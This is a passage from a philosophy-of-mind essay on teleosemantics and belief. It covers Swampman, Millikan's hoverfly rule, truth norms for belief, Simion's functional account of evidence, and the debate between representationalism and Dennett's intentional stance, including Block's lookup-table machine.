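Dennett also accepts that such contents are indeterminate. If they are right, there is often no fact about whether the frog has made a mistake, and so no fact about what it ought to have signalled. That seems tolerable for a frog but would be a serious problem if it were true of people.

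### Near and distant conditions

*Fly*, *food* and *small dark moving thing* can all describe the same passing object. Dretske's magnetic bacteria raise a different problem, because the magnetic field around a bacterium and the oxygen-free mud below it are separate things. The bacteria follow the field, which normally leads them down to the mud. A bar magnet held nearby can instead lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them.

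The bacteria appear to make the kind of mistake Dretske was looking for, one that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation, but whether it is a mistake depends on the function of their tiny magnets. If the magnets' function is to indicate the direction of the surrounding field, they worked correctly, because they lined up with it as they always do. They misrepresented something only if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen. A second sense would not settle the matter. If the bacteria could also detect dim light, their state might just mean *magnetic north or dim light*, which is why Dretske turned to creatures that can keep learning new signs.

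This is called the problem of distal content, and it arises for people too. When we see a chair across the room, light from the chair reaches our eyes, but we try to sit on the chair, not the light. Baker and colleagues describe a similar problem in neuroscience. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. They might represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects, or a bit of visual texture, and we can't tell which from correlation alone.

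Millikan's theory handles these cases well. A magnetic field doesn't keep a bacterium alive, and light reflected from a fly doesn't feed a frog. So the bacterium's state is about oxygen-free water, and the bar magnet causes a mistake. If Neander's theory applies to bacteria at all, it seems to imply that their state is about the field, since oxygen has no effect on the magnets inside them.

Some critics doubt that Neander can consistently treat responding to light as only a means of responding to the small dark thing. Responding to small dark things is itself only a means of getting food, so it isn't obvious why the content should be the small dark thing rather than food. Neander can answer that the eye doesn't respond to food as such, but then content depends on causes as well as on means and ends.

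### Needs that a creature cannot detect

Pietroski's example of the kimu shows what can happen when need alone determines content. Kimu climb towards red things at dawn, and so avoid the snorf, which they cannot recognise. One kimu might see a red flag among the snorf, as in Pietroski's example, enter state B and go to join them. Another might enter state B because of a blow to the head, with nothing red in view, and happen to wander somewhere without snorf.

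If B means *no snorf this way*, the first kimu is wrong and the second is right, though only by luck. If B means *red*, the first is right and the second is wrong. So on Millikan's theory the first kimu ought not to have been in state B, even though it could not have discovered this from what it could see. That fits badly with Dennett's rule that what a creature ought to believe depends partly on what it can perceive.

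Carolyn Price defends Millikan's reading, arguing that it makes better sense of the kimu's behaviour because avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. But people climb hills to see sunrises, and that seems to be a good enough reason.

Withrington describes a real case much like the kimu. Spix's disc-winged bats roost inside tubular leaves and call from there to guide other members of their group. Roosts protect the bats from predators, so a theory based only on benefit would seem to imply the call means something like *safe place here*. Biologists say that it signals the roost's location. These two readings differ less than in the snorf case, because bats really are safer in a roost. But if a bat called from a leaf with a snake waiting outside, its call would be true on the biologists' reading and false on the other.

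### A duplicate with no past

These disputes are about which part of a creature's history matters. Donald Davidson imagined a creature with no history. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns it into a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of Davidson. This Swampman moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody notices the difference. The likeness must be a coincidence because being copied from Davidson might itself count as a kind of history.

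The argument against teleosemantics runs as follows:

1. At the moment he appears, Swampman is physically just like Davidson.
2. Davidson has beliefs, and whether someone has beliefs depends on what they are like now, so Swampman has beliefs too.
3. Selected functions depend on history, so no part of Swampman has a selected function.
4. If beliefs get their content from selected functions, then Swampman has no beliefs, which contradicts the second step.

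Davidson denied that Swampman had any thoughts. He reasoned that Swampman couldn't recognise Davidson's friends, because Swampman had never met them. Millikan had already described a similar double in 1984, and had denied that it had beliefs because it had no evolutionary past. By contrast, on Dennett's 1981 account, Swampman is a believer if we can reliably predict his behaviour by treating him as one.

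### Accepting that Swampman has no beliefs

In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan (1996) rejects the second step. She argues that belief is what she calls a real kind, a group whose members are alike for a reason, so that we can learn about some by studying others. Human beings form a real kind because they share ancestors and genes, and because selection has kept them similar, so we can learn about Davidson's salivation reflex by studying other people. Davidson and Swampman also form a real kind, since they have the same inner structure. But no single reason explains why the rest of us are like Swampman. He probably has a salivation reflex, but we can infer this only from his match with Davidson.

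Millikan adds that nothing in Swampman can work properly or improperly. If his brain would make good soup for a cannibal, making soup is as much its function as thinking is. So there is no standard by which his states could be true or false. This follows if thinking requires functions that come from selection, but the soup example will not persuade someone who doubts that it does.

Her other argument does not assume that thinking needs selected functions. Suppose Swampman's thoughts are about whatever he is now disposed to respond to. He would respond to Davidson's wife, but he might also take her sister for her in the garden, or fail to recognise her in a good disguise. He would respond to rabbits, and also to mechanical rabbits at Disneyland. To say which of these are mistakes, we need to know which conditions are normal for him. We can tell what is normal for Davidson from the conditions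 in which he learned to recognise people and rabbits. But Swampman has never learned anything, and he belongs to no species whose usual conditions we could look at instead.

This is a strong argument, because causal theories also had trouble defining good conditions. But the argument shows that it is hard to say what Swampman's thoughts are about, and he might still have thoughts with less definite contents than ours.

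It is also hard to accept that Swampman has no thoughts at all. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, borrows from Shakespeare's Shylock to express this intuition, asking whether Swampman doesn't laugh if you tickle him. Many philosophers think consciousness depends only on a person's present physical state. If so, Swampman can have a sensation of red, and it presumably seems to him that something is red, which looks like a state with content. Dretske avoided this conclusion by denying that view of consciousness. Neander and Papineau hold instead that Swampman could be conscious without having any states that are about anything. Either way, accepting Millikan's result requires accepting a controversial view of consciousness.

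### Whether the case matters for actual minds

Another reply is that Swampman is irrelevant because teleosemantics is a theory about what belief is, not about what people would say in imaginary cases. People in 1700 could easily have imagined water that wasn't H2O, but if water is H2O, what they imagined would have been impossible. Millikan and Neander argue that we make a similar mistake when we imagine Swampman with beliefs.

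Papineau, in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman*, treats teleosemantics as a scientific reduction, a claim about what beliefs are in the actual world. He therefore doesn't need to reject the intuition that a creature without a history could have beliefs. The mere possibility of such a creature would not count against the theory, any more than an imaginary planet counts against a theory of the actual planets. Schulte objects that this concedes too much, because if a state could be a belief without any history of selection, it is hard to see how being a belief could consist in having such a history.

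Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that we can raise the same objection using only organisms that really exist. Ordinary mutations might produce such real cases. The first animal with a useful new detector has it by chance, before selection has favoured it for anything. Its descendants may have exactly the same detector, which now has a function. On a theory that relies only on natural selection, the descendants' detector represents something and the first animal's does not, though both guide behaviour in the same way. This is less shocking than the verdict on Swampman, since the rest of the animal has an evolutionary history.

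Rama (2024), in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, also asks for an account of what makes a system's states about something now. A history of selection may explain how an animal came to have a detector without explaining why its states are about anything now.

### Functions that need less history

Some philosophers would rather change the theory of functions so that Swampman can have beliefs. Lalor suggests that Swampman's states acquire content once the reason they persist gives them functions. Suppose that on his first afternoon an inner state leads Swampman to a tap, and drinking keeps him alive. He still has that state a week later partly because it led him to water. Shea's theory allows for this because it counts outcomes that have helped an individual survive. Learning from rewards would have a similar effect.

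On this view, Swampman begins with no beliefs and gains them gradually. If he says "there's water in the kitchen" on the first day and again a month later, only the second remark may express a belief, though he notices no change. Some of his states may never acquire content. Millikan gives the example of molybdenum, a metal many people have a concept of but never act on. Davidson's thoughts were about molybdenum because of how he learned the word, but Swampman's corresponding states might never be about anything unless he reads some chemistry.

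Bence Nanay's theory gives Swampman functions immediately. Roughly, a trait has the function of doing whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness, and a state that directly guides action represents whatever the organism would benefit from having it indicate. This seems too permissive. A frog would benefit if its fly signal indicated herons, but that doesn't make the signal about herons. Gualtiero Piccinini ties functions to regular contributions to goals such as survival. But which contributions are regular depends on a population that may extend into the past, and Swampman doesn't obviously belong to one.

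The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* discusses a simpler way to give Swampman beliefs at once. The idea is that we can explain his thoughts well by treating them as if something had shaped them to match the world, much as we explain a chess grandmaster's moves by the desire to win. The post objects that no such process shaped them. If being able to usefully treat them that way is enough, then history no longer determines their content, and we are back to Dennett's intentional stance.

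## From what a state is for to what ought to be believed

If a frog's signal means that food is nearby, the signal is false when an airgun pellet sets it off, but the frog is not to blame. Most defenders of teleosemantics think that a false belief likewise fails to do what beliefs are for, but that this failure doesn't breach any duty.

We need a further premise to get from what beliefs are for to what anyone ought to believe. In *Normativity and Judgement* (Papineau and Tanney 1999), Papineau argues that moral or personal values supply it, particularly the value people place on truth. On this view, a doctor ought to avoid false beliefs about her patients' allergies mainly because her mistakes could kill someone, rather than because of the function of belief.

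Other philosophers think functions can explain more. Millikan uses them to explain what it is to follow a rule, and some epistemologists use them to explain which beliefs are justified.

### The hoverfly's rule

Saul Kripke, developing an idea of Ludwig Wittgenstein's, asked what makes it true that a person means addition by "plus". Suppose she has never added numbers as large as 57. Her answers so far fit addition, but they fit an invented operation called "quus" equally well. Quus gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. She ought to say that 68 plus 57 is 125 if she means addition, and 5 if she means quus. What she is disposed to say doesn't settle which she means, because people are disposed to make mistakes, and some numbers are too large for anyone to add. An instruction she has given herself doesn't settle it either, because we could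 interpret the instruction in more than one way too.

Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, approaches the problem through an insect. Male hoverflies hover in one spot and dart after passing females. A female cruises at about 8 metres per second, and the male first detects her at about 0.7 metres. He accelerates at 30 to 35 metres per second squared. Given these figures, he will intercept her if he turns as follows:

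turn = *θ* − *ω*/10 ± 180°

Here *θ* is how far her image lies from the centre of his retina, in degrees, and *ω* is how fast it moves across the retina, in degrees per second. Both are positive in one direction and negative in the other. If the image is at 60° and moving at 100° per second, the result is 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, so he should turn 130° in the negative direction.

This takes him away from her, but she is already moving fast and he is starting from rest. If she is flying straight at him and he sets off in the direction she is going, she will catch up with him in about a tenth of a second. The biologists Collett and Land, whose work Millikan relies on, found that males apply the same rule to dried peas and flying blocks of wood.

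The fly seems very unlikely to do this sum or to have any inner statement of the rule. Millikan holds that the fly follows the rule because he has inherited a mechanism that spread among his ancestors partly by making them turn this way. That history also sets a standard that the fly can fail to meet. A blind male has no tendency to conform to the rule, but he still ought to, in the same sense that a diseased heart ought to pump. If a gust of wind spins a fly to the right angle, his turn fits the rule, but he hasn't followed it.

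To test this answer, Millikan invents a hoverfly version of quus. Suppose no male has ever met a female whose image moved at between 500° and 510° per second. Then every past success also fits the "quoverfly rule", which is the same except that the male should do nothing at those speeds. If an image now appears at 60°, moving at 505° per second, the original rule requires a turn of 170.5° and the quoverfly rule requires none. Millikan replies that the exception played no part in any ancestor's success, so an explanation of why the mechanism spread would leave it out. Similarly, a red coat with a fur lining keeps its owner warm because of its lining, not its colour. She gives the same answer even if all hoverflies have a blind spot at those speeds, since doing nothing never helped any of them mate.

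Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) take the point further with a rule under which the fly should destroy itself at speeds that have never occurred. Millikan can reject this rule for the same reason, but only if it is the original rule with something added, rather than a rule that is simpler than the original when stated in another vocabulary. She admits that she is assuming this and treats defending it as a separate problem. That seems reasonable, but it means that selection picks out a rule only given a view about which regularities in nature are genuine.

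Her answer is also much less detailed for addition than for hoverflies. Selection presumably didn't favour meaning addition in particular, so she relies on general mechanisms for forming concepts, which people put to a new use when they are taught arithmetic. She leaves psychologists to explain how those mechanisms work.

### Following the evidence and getting it right

Millikan calls the male hoverfly's rule *proximal* because it concerns what happens at his own sense organs. It is a means of following a *distal* rule about the world beyond them, which is to catch any female he sees. A male who darts after a distant bird has followed the proximal rule perfectly but has not caught a female.

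She thinks believers are in much the same position. The distal rule for beliefs about snow in Atlanta is to believe that it is snowing there only if it is. Proximal rules concern how to respond to what we see, hear and already think, and they are a fallible means to the distal end. Different people may use different means. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, can't have relied on the same cues as most English speakers, but we still count her as having spoken English.

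These two sorts of rule resemble two familiar epistemic norms, that one should believe what the evidence supports and that one should believe only what is true. The rabbit that fled from the wind may have satisfied the first norm but not the second. But selection can favour a proximal rule that is a poor guide to the truth. Rats avoid any food whose taste was followed by illness. If a rat eats soap and then falls ill from an infection, Millikan holds that avoiding soap becomes one of its biological purposes, even if soap is harmless to rats. A rat could acquire the purpose of avoiding corn in the same way, and starve because corn was the only food available.

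The cautious eater is a similar case. If selection favoured treating its food as poison, then the animal ought, in the functional sense, to treat it that way, even though its evidence suggests that the food is probably safe. So we can derive epistemic norms from a function only if the function is itself epistemic, such as forming true beliefs.

### The truth norm and its critics

Many philosophers think that belief has a norm of its own, whatever its biological function. Ralph Wedgwood holds that a belief is correct if and only if its content is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* compares this truth norm to the rules of a game to explain how it could be part of the nature of belief. Being subject to the rules of chess is part of playing chess, and being subject to the truth norm may likewise be part of believing something.

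It has proved hard to turn this idea into a statement about what people ought to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) discusses three versions, which differ in what they imply about a given claim *p*:

| Proposed norm | If *p* is true | If *p* is false |
|---|---|---|
| One ought to believe *p* if and only if *p* is true | One ought to believe *p* | One has no obligation to believe *p* |
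| One ought to believe *p* only if *p* is true | Nothing follows | One has no obligation to believe *p* |
| One may believe *p* if and only if *p* is true | One may believe *p* | One ought not to believe *p* |

Nobody could satisfy the norm in the top row, since it requires us to believe every truth, including how many leaves are on every hedge. The norm in the middle row doesn't forbid false beliefs. The version with "may" avoids both problems, but critics object that it is too weak to explain why we ought to follow the evidence.

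Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, argue for a truth norm by considering what happens when people wonder what to believe. When a president announces that another country has weapons of mass destruction, a listener may ask herself whether to believe it. She can answer only by asking whether the country has such weapons. If she were deciding whether to assume it for the sake of argument, or to imagine it, she wouldn't need to ask whether it was true.

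Shah and Velleman argue that we can't explain this just by saying that beliefs are states that respond to evidence. Wishful thinking sometimes influences belief, so a state can be a belief while responding to evidence only loosely. If the concept of belief required nothing more, the listener could give her wishes some weight in deciding what to believe, as long as she gave the evidence some weight too. But she has to set her wishes aside. Shah and Velleman conclude that anyone who thinks of a state as a belief already applies to it the standard of being correct if and only if it is true.

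The argument seems right about deliberation, but it concerns the concept of belief. Shah and Velleman accept that many beliefs form without the believer using that concept. A rabbit presumably never wonders whether to believe there is a fox in the hedge. We can judge the rabbit's belief by whether it is true, but it doesn't follow that this standard is what makes it a belief.

One of the two had earlier tried to derive the standard from how our minds regulate beliefs for truth. They now hold that how something regulates a state doesn't settle how the state ought to turn out. A defender of teleosemantics could answer that a history of selection does settle it, at least in the functional sense of "ought". Owens (2003), in *Does belief have an aim?*, argues that guessing aims at the truth but believing does not.

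Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss deny any essential connection between norms and content. In *Against Content Normativity* (2009), they accept that beliefs have conditions under which they are correct, but call this fact "normatively innocent". Sorting beliefs into true and false doesn't imply that anyone ought to have the true ones, just as sorting pebbles by weight doesn't imply that anyone ought to have the heavy ones.

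They also doubt that the truth norm could guide anyone. A person wondering whether there is a fox in the hedge can apply the norm only after deciding whether there is one, and by then she has already formed the belief it was supposed to guide. Steglich-Petersen replies in *The No Guidance Argument* (2013) that this takes too narrow a view of how a norm can influence behaviour. Someone who cares about avoiding false beliefs might, for instance, look in the hedge before making up her mind.

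Their other argument targets theories on which our thoughts get their content from norms we follow. If following a norm involves accepting it, that acceptance is itself a mental state with content, so it would need another norm to give it content, and so on without end. If people can follow a norm without accepting it, the norm seems to be an idle label for how they happen to think. *Rules Regresses* replies that the choice between regress and idleness is not quite so simple.

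Millikan's hoverfly suggests a solution. The fly follows a rule without accepting or representing it, and his ancestors' conformity to that rule explains why he turns as he does. So if norms do help determine content, functional norms are better candidates than a norm that people must understand before they can follow it.

### Evidence within reach

Peter Graham tries to derive an epistemic norm from a function. The norm concerns *entitlement*, a kind of justification a belief can have even if the believer can't argue for it. Suppose selection favoured a visual system because it reliably produced true beliefs. On Graham's account, someone is entitled to the beliefs this system produces as long as it is working in the way that made it reliable when it was selected. Such a belief can still be false, as when unusual lighting fools a healthy eye. Babies and animals can have entitlement too. The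 cautious eater's aversion wouldn't qualify, because selection favoured it for keeping the animal safe and not for being accurate.

Simion, in *Resistance to Evidence* (2024), also bases justification on function, but she thinks the function of our cognitive capacities is to produce knowledge, not just true belief. On her account, functions depend on history, as selected functions do, but she classifies them by the kind of benefit that helps explain why a thing exists. So a heart has a biological function and a capacity for knowledge has an epistemic one.

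Simion uses this account to explain why people sometimes ought to have beliefs they lack. A heart in a vat of orange juice works properly if it keeps pumping at the normal rate, but lungs malfunction if they take in too little oxygen from ordinary air. She argues that our cognitive capacities are like lungs. These capacities malfunction if they take in the wrong things, as when someone forms beliefs from wishes, or if they fail to take in easily available evidence.

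On Simion's account, a fact *e* is part of a person's evidence for *p* if they are in a position to know *e*, and *e* makes *p* more probable given the rest of their evidence. What people are in a position to know depends on the kind of creature they are and on their surroundings. It includes a table right in front of them, but not a letter under the doormat or everything at the edge of a crowded scene. A car in the driveway is evidence for Simion that its owner is home, but not for her three-year-old son, who can't yet make the connection. But a sexist man can't excuse himself by saying he is unable to believe what women tell him, because people with the same kind of mind can.

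One of her examples is Dave, a detective who is investigating a murder. He finds the butler's gloves covered in blood, the butler's fingerprints on the weapon and a letter in which the butler confesses. But the butler is a close friend, and Dave can't bring himself to believe that he did it. To put numbers on this, suppose that the odds of the butler's guilt were 1 to 9 before the search. Suppose also that each find is ten times likelier if he is guilty than if he is innocent, independently of the others. The odds are now:

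1/9 × 10 × 10 × 10 ≈ 111 to 1

This is a probability of about 0.99. On Simion's account, Dave ought to believe that the butler did it, and his failure to believe it is a malfunction. If he then learned that the blood and the letter were left over from an amateur play, the odds would fall to 10 to 9, a probability of about 0.53, and he would no longer be obliged to believe it.

The "may" version of the truth norm allows Dave to believe that the butler is guilty if the butler is in fact guilty, but never requires him to. Dennett's rule, applied without exceptions, would attribute this belief to Dave even though he lacks it.

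People can also miss evidence because they aren't paying attention. In *Epistemic Oughts of Attention*, Simion contrasts her view with Stewart Cohen's, on which people ought to form a belief only if they are attending to the matter. Dave has been thinking about who did it, so he meets Cohen's condition. But Simion also describes Alice, who looks straight at a table and forms no belief about it, and Cohen's condition may excuse her. That seems sensible in her case, but the condition seems too lenient for Simion's example of a racist professor who doesn't notice when Black students raise their hands, and so believes that they don't participate much in class.

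It is less clear that Dave has malfunctioned. Simion points out that brains with abnormally low plasticity (the ability to change in response to experience) learn poorly from new stimuli, but nothing in the story suggests that Dave's brain is abnormal. Selection may have favoured some reluctance to think badly of friends, as it may have favoured parents' high opinion of their children. Simion could answer that this reluctance serves a biological function while interfering with an epistemic one. But on her definition, the benefit of knowledge has to help explain why the capacity exists, presumably because knowledge helped our ancestors to survive. It is hard to see why loyalty should count as a malfunction in cases where it served them better than knowledge did.

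Papineau also asks where the obligation comes from. Practices in the Mafia may persist because they achieve what the Mafia values, which would give them functions and norms, but those norms don't seem to have real authority. Simion replies that knowledge, unlike efficient killing, belongs to a domain that is generally good for us. This is plausible, but it adds a premise about value to the facts about function, as Papineau said we would have to.

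### Three relations to a norm

A pigeon wanders across a chessboard and happens to push a bishop along a diagonal. A second pigeon does the same because its trainer has rewarded it only for diagonal pushes. A chess player moves the bishop diagonally because she knows that the rules require it. All three moves are legal, but they illustrate different relations to a norm:

- **Being assessable by it.** We can say whether the thing meets the norm, whatever explains its behaviour. This is true of both pigeons and the player.
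- **Having been shaped to conform to it.** Selection, learning or training made the thing as it is because conforming had good results. This is true of the trained pigeon and the hoverfly.
- **Being guided by it as a reason.** The thing conforms because it takes the norm to count in favour of doing so. Of the three, this is true only of the player.

All beliefs can be assessed for truth. If teleosemantics is right, selection or learning has also shaped the mechanisms behind beliefs to produce or use true ones, at least often enough to be useful. But many norms apply to things that can't be guided by them. Matthew Chrisman, whose view Simion discusses, compares "you ought to believe that you are reading this" with "clock chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour". He thinks both can be true even though clocks can't choose when to strike and people can't choose what to believe.

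### Whether believers must respond to reasons

Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom ask more of a believer than this. Sellars held that when we say someone knows something, we are treating it as something she can justify, not just describing what caused her state. Brandom makes a similar point about content using a parrot trained to say "that's red" whenever it sees something red. A child may be no more reliable at spotting red, but she knows that a red ball is coloured and isn't green, and that bad light is a reason for doubt. In Brandom's view, to believe something is to commit oneself to what follows from it and to be open to other people's demands for reasons. The parrot doesn't do this, so its squawk doesn't express a belief, however well its trainer has shaped it.

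This explains what the parrot lacks better than reliability does, but it is open to the regress that Glüer and Wikforss describe. A child can't learn her first language by obeying its rules, because she would need a language to understand them. Sellars saw this, and used the dance of the bees to show how behaviour can occur because it fits a pattern, even when the animal has no idea of the pattern. Adults who know the rules train children to speak as they ought to, and the children later learn to correct themselves. So even on Sellars's view, norms shape how people behave before people can follow them.

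Brandom starts from the practice of treating one another's moves as correct or incorrect, which people can do before anyone has stated a rule. But they can be wrong to treat a move as correct, so the practice itself is subject to norms, and Brandom accepts that it is "norms all the way down". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics object that this doesn't explain how a practice comes to have norms.

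Animals and infants are a more direct problem for Brandom. Suppose the rabbit bolts at the rustle, sees a blackbird hop out of the hedge, and goes back to feeding. The natural explanation is that it believed there was a predator and then changed its mind, although it can't give or ask for reasons. Infants can't either, and it is hard to see how they could learn to without already having some beliefs about the people teaching them. Brandom can reply that rabbits and infants have beliefs only in a thinner sense. But if those thinner beliefs can be true or false, and can combine with desires to explain behaviour, the disagreement begins to look like one about the word "belief".

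There may also be a case between being shaped by a norm and being guided by it as a reason. Simion remarks that someone can treat a fact as evidence without believing that it is evidence, just as she can treat her cat as a friend without believing that it is one. The rabbit seems to treat the blackbird as evidence in this way. It responds to a reason without having any thought about what it ought to believe. The hoverfly's rule doesn't allow it to do even this, because the rule depends only on where the image is and how fast the image is moving.

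Guidance by norms seems to matter more for criticism than for belief. If a colleague tells Dave that he ought to believe that the butler did it, he may face what he has found. Saying anything like that to the rabbit would be pointless. This is a good reason to treat Dave as answerable for his beliefs in a way the rabbit isn't, but not to deny that the rabbit has beliefs.

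## Belief as an internal state, and a theory that combines the approaches

Representationalists hold that believing consists in having the right internal states. The rabbit's behaviour is good evidence that it has those states, but the evidence could mislead us, so a representationalist would want to know what is going on inside the rabbit before agreeing that it has beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) orders theories of belief by how much internal structure they require, with representationalism at the demanding end. It quotes Eric Schwitzgebel's estimate that most contemporary philosophers of mind probably accept some version of representationalism.

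### Sentences in the belief box

In Jerry Fodor's version, someone believes that there is a fox in the hedge if they have an internal state that plays the role of a belief and means that there is a fox in the hedge. Fodor took this state to be a sentence in an inner code, the *language of thought*, which nobody can observe by introspection. Pautz (2021) describes the believer as having this sentence in a "belief box", a metaphor for a way of using the sentence. Perception and reasoning put sentences into the box, further reasoning draws on them, and together with desires they lead to action. If the same sentence were in the "desire box", the person would want there to be a fox in the hedge.

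One reason to think beliefs are internal states is that they seem to cause what people do. Suppose a man believes that there is cake in the kitchen and also that he has left the oven on. Either belief would give him a good enough reason to go to the kitchen, but he may have gone only because of the oven. If the two beliefs are separate internal states, this would be true because the belief about the oven caused him to get up and the belief about the cake did not. If having beliefs is only a matter of fitting an interpretation, both beliefs fit what he did. An interpretationist can answer that he would have stayed in his chair if he had remembered turning the oven off. That is probably right, but presumably something inside him explains why he would have stayed.

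Curry (2018), in *How Beliefs Are Like Colors*, argues that to believe something in the everyday sense is to be disposed to act, react, think and feel in a pattern that someone attributing the belief identifies with taking the world to be a certain way. Some cognitive scientists posit internal states that they also call beliefs, but on Curry's view these are not what people attribute to one another and to their cats in everyday talk of belief. This view protects everyday beliefs from surprising findings in brain science, but it makes it harder to say what the belief about the oven caused that the belief about the cake didn't.

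Fodor's other main argument, which he developed with Zenon Pylyshyn in 1988, starts from the observation that anyone who can think that the fox is chasing the rabbit can also think that the rabbit is chasing the fox. We should expect this if thoughts have parts that can recur in different positions, as words do. With 10 names and 5 verbs like "chases", a thinker can form 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 thoughts from only 15 parts. A creature that stored each thought as an unstructured whole would need 500 separate states, and the fact that it had one would give us no reason to expect it to have the others.

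The argument supports the view that beliefs have some kind of structure, but not obviously a sentence-like one. A map is not a sentence, yet a map that can show the pond north of the barn can also show the barn north of the pond.

Dennett gives a related argument, based on how hard it is to build anything with abilities like ours. Making a system handle 10% more words or other inputs tends to make it more complex by orders of magnitude. The brain is finite, compact and fast, yet it can keep learning almost without limit, so it must have some efficient way of building new representations out of old ones. Human language is our only model of how to do this, so Dennett expects some loose version of the language of thought to prove correct. But he insists that this is a hypothesis about what produces the patterns in our behaviour, and that we can be sure of the patterns without it. If the hypothesis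 turned out to be false, Fodor would have to conclude that we have no beliefs, while Dennett would conclude that our brains produce them in some other way.

### What a functional role settles

On the belief-box view, a state is a belief because of its functional role, meaning its typical causes and effects. Some philosophers also use this role to explain the belief's content. This works best for logical words. Suppose a thinker has a mental symbol, #, and is disposed to infer both A and B from "A # B", and to infer "A # B" from A and B together. The symbol then seems to mean *and*. It can't mean *or*, because inferring A from "A # B" would then lead from a truth to a falsehood whenever A was false and B was true. In *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, Chalmers describes a common version of this theory, on which a symbol has whatever content makes certain key inferences valid.

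It is hard to say how alike two people's states must be to count as the same belief. Some functionalists identified each type of mental state with a type of state in a computer program. Stich reports Dennett's objection that you and I are no more likely to run the same program than to have chemically identical brains. If our programs differ, the theory would imply that we can't both believe that snow is white. Dennett also feared that psychologists might one day show that nobody has beliefs, and so nobody acts responsibly. A functionalist can reply that only a rough similarity of role matters. This is sensible, but a zoologist and a small child draw very different conclusions from "that's a fox", so we would need to know which differences to ignore.

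Theories of this kind also differ over whether a role includes anything outside the creature's body. If it covers only what happens between the sense organs and the muscles, the creature's present organisation settles the role. Physical duplicates would then have all the same beliefs, and Swampman would believe what Davidson believed. But people on Earth and their duplicates on Twin Earth have states with the same internal role, and many philosophers think these states are about different liquids. One response is to include the liquid in the role. Another is to use the role to determine whether a state is a belief, and an external condition, such as Fodor's causal links or Dretske's history of learning, to determine what it is about.

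### Same behaviour, different insides

Dennett's robots Ruth and Sally both behave as Mary does, but only Ruth's internal processes copy Mary's. Suppose someone asks all three to multiply 23 by 12. Mary and Ruth add 230 to 46, while Sally adds up twelve 23s. All three answer 276, but Sally may take longer and make different mistakes. Dennett still attributes the same beliefs to all three. As Stich explains, Dennett takes beliefs to be *abstracta*, constructs we use to predict what someone will do. A centre of gravity is a construct of the same sort, used in calculations but not a physical part of the object.

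Fodor can agree that Sally believes the answer is 276, provided she too ends up with an internal state that means this and uses it as a belief. Her different way of doing sums matters to a psychologist who wants to explain her mistakes, but it doesn't show that she lacks beliefs. The example is a problem mainly for functionalists who require believers to share a program.

Ned Block described a machine that Fodor and Dennett seem bound to disagree about. Suppose that at each point in a typed conversation there are 1,000 things a person might sensibly type next. Block's programmers write a good reply to each of them, then a good reply to each of the million possible pairs of remarks, and so on. The machine looks up the conversation so far in a table and prints the reply listed beside it. It might say something thoughtful about where foxes hunt, but the programmers did all the thinking in advance.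 In *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, Pautz discusses a robot version, usually known as Blockhead, that has all of some person's dispositions to respond to what happens around them.

A representationalist can say that Blockhead believes nothing, because it has no separate states that stand for foxes or hedges and take part in reasoning. Blockhead seems to meet Dennett's 1981 criterion for being a believer in the full sense, since we could predict it as reliably as a person. His best reply is that no such machine could exist, because by the twenty-seventh remark its table would need 10⁸¹ entries, more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real machine that could talk like this would have to generate its replies from compact general principles. Dennett had already conceded, in discussing the elaborate thermostat, that versatile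 behaviour needs a complex mechanism.

This explains why behaviour is such good evidence of belief. But Block's argument concerns what belief is, and it requires only that the machine be conceivable. Dennett could refuse to trust anyone's intuitions about a machine larger than the universe, which seems fair. He could also let the interpreter look inside the machine. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that Donald Davidson's interpreter knows only a person's behaviour, while David Lewis's knows every physical fact about the person. An interpreter like Lewis's could find the table and decline to attribute any beliefs, but belief would then depend partly on internal structure.

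Pautz gives a case that favours the other side, in which an early human has a separate brain state for each belief and a twin has exactly the same experiences and dispositions. The twin's behaviour comes from a neural network that does not divide into separate states for separate beliefs. When the twin sees a ripe tomato and reaches for it, it surely believes that something red and round is there. Pautz then asks us to imagine switching between the two kinds of brain every hour. We would notice no difference, and it is hard to accept that our beliefs would disappear and come back each time.

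Pautz seems right to call a network like this a believer if it could have all the same dispositions, including the systematic ones, though a representationalist might doubt that it could. Together, the twin and Blockhead suggest that believing requires some kind of internal organisation, but not a separate state for each belief.

### Beliefs that nobody stored

Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program complain that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. This description was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. The rival program represented a good deal explicitly, but nothing in it meant *get the queen out early*. The habit arose from the way its other procedures worked together. Dennett concluded that we can accurately attribute an attitude to a system even when none of its internal states has that attitude's content.

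Fodor answered in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that his theory never required a system to represent the rules it follows. Someone may always infer Q from P and "if P then Q" without representing that rule. The theory requires explicit representations only of the things the system reasons about, which for a chess program are positions and moves. Fodor can therefore treat the designer's remark as a description of how the program tends to choose among the moves it represents. This is a good reply for the chess program, but it means that when we say someone thinks they should always arrive early, we may be describing a habit and not one of Fodor's internal sentences.

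Ordinary facts that few people have thought about create a similar difficulty. In Dennett's example, most people believe that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats, though hardly anyone has considered the matter. Chalmers notes that someone who believes *p* arguably also believes *p or q*, for every *q*. If so, everyone has infinitely many beliefs, and no brain could store them all separately.

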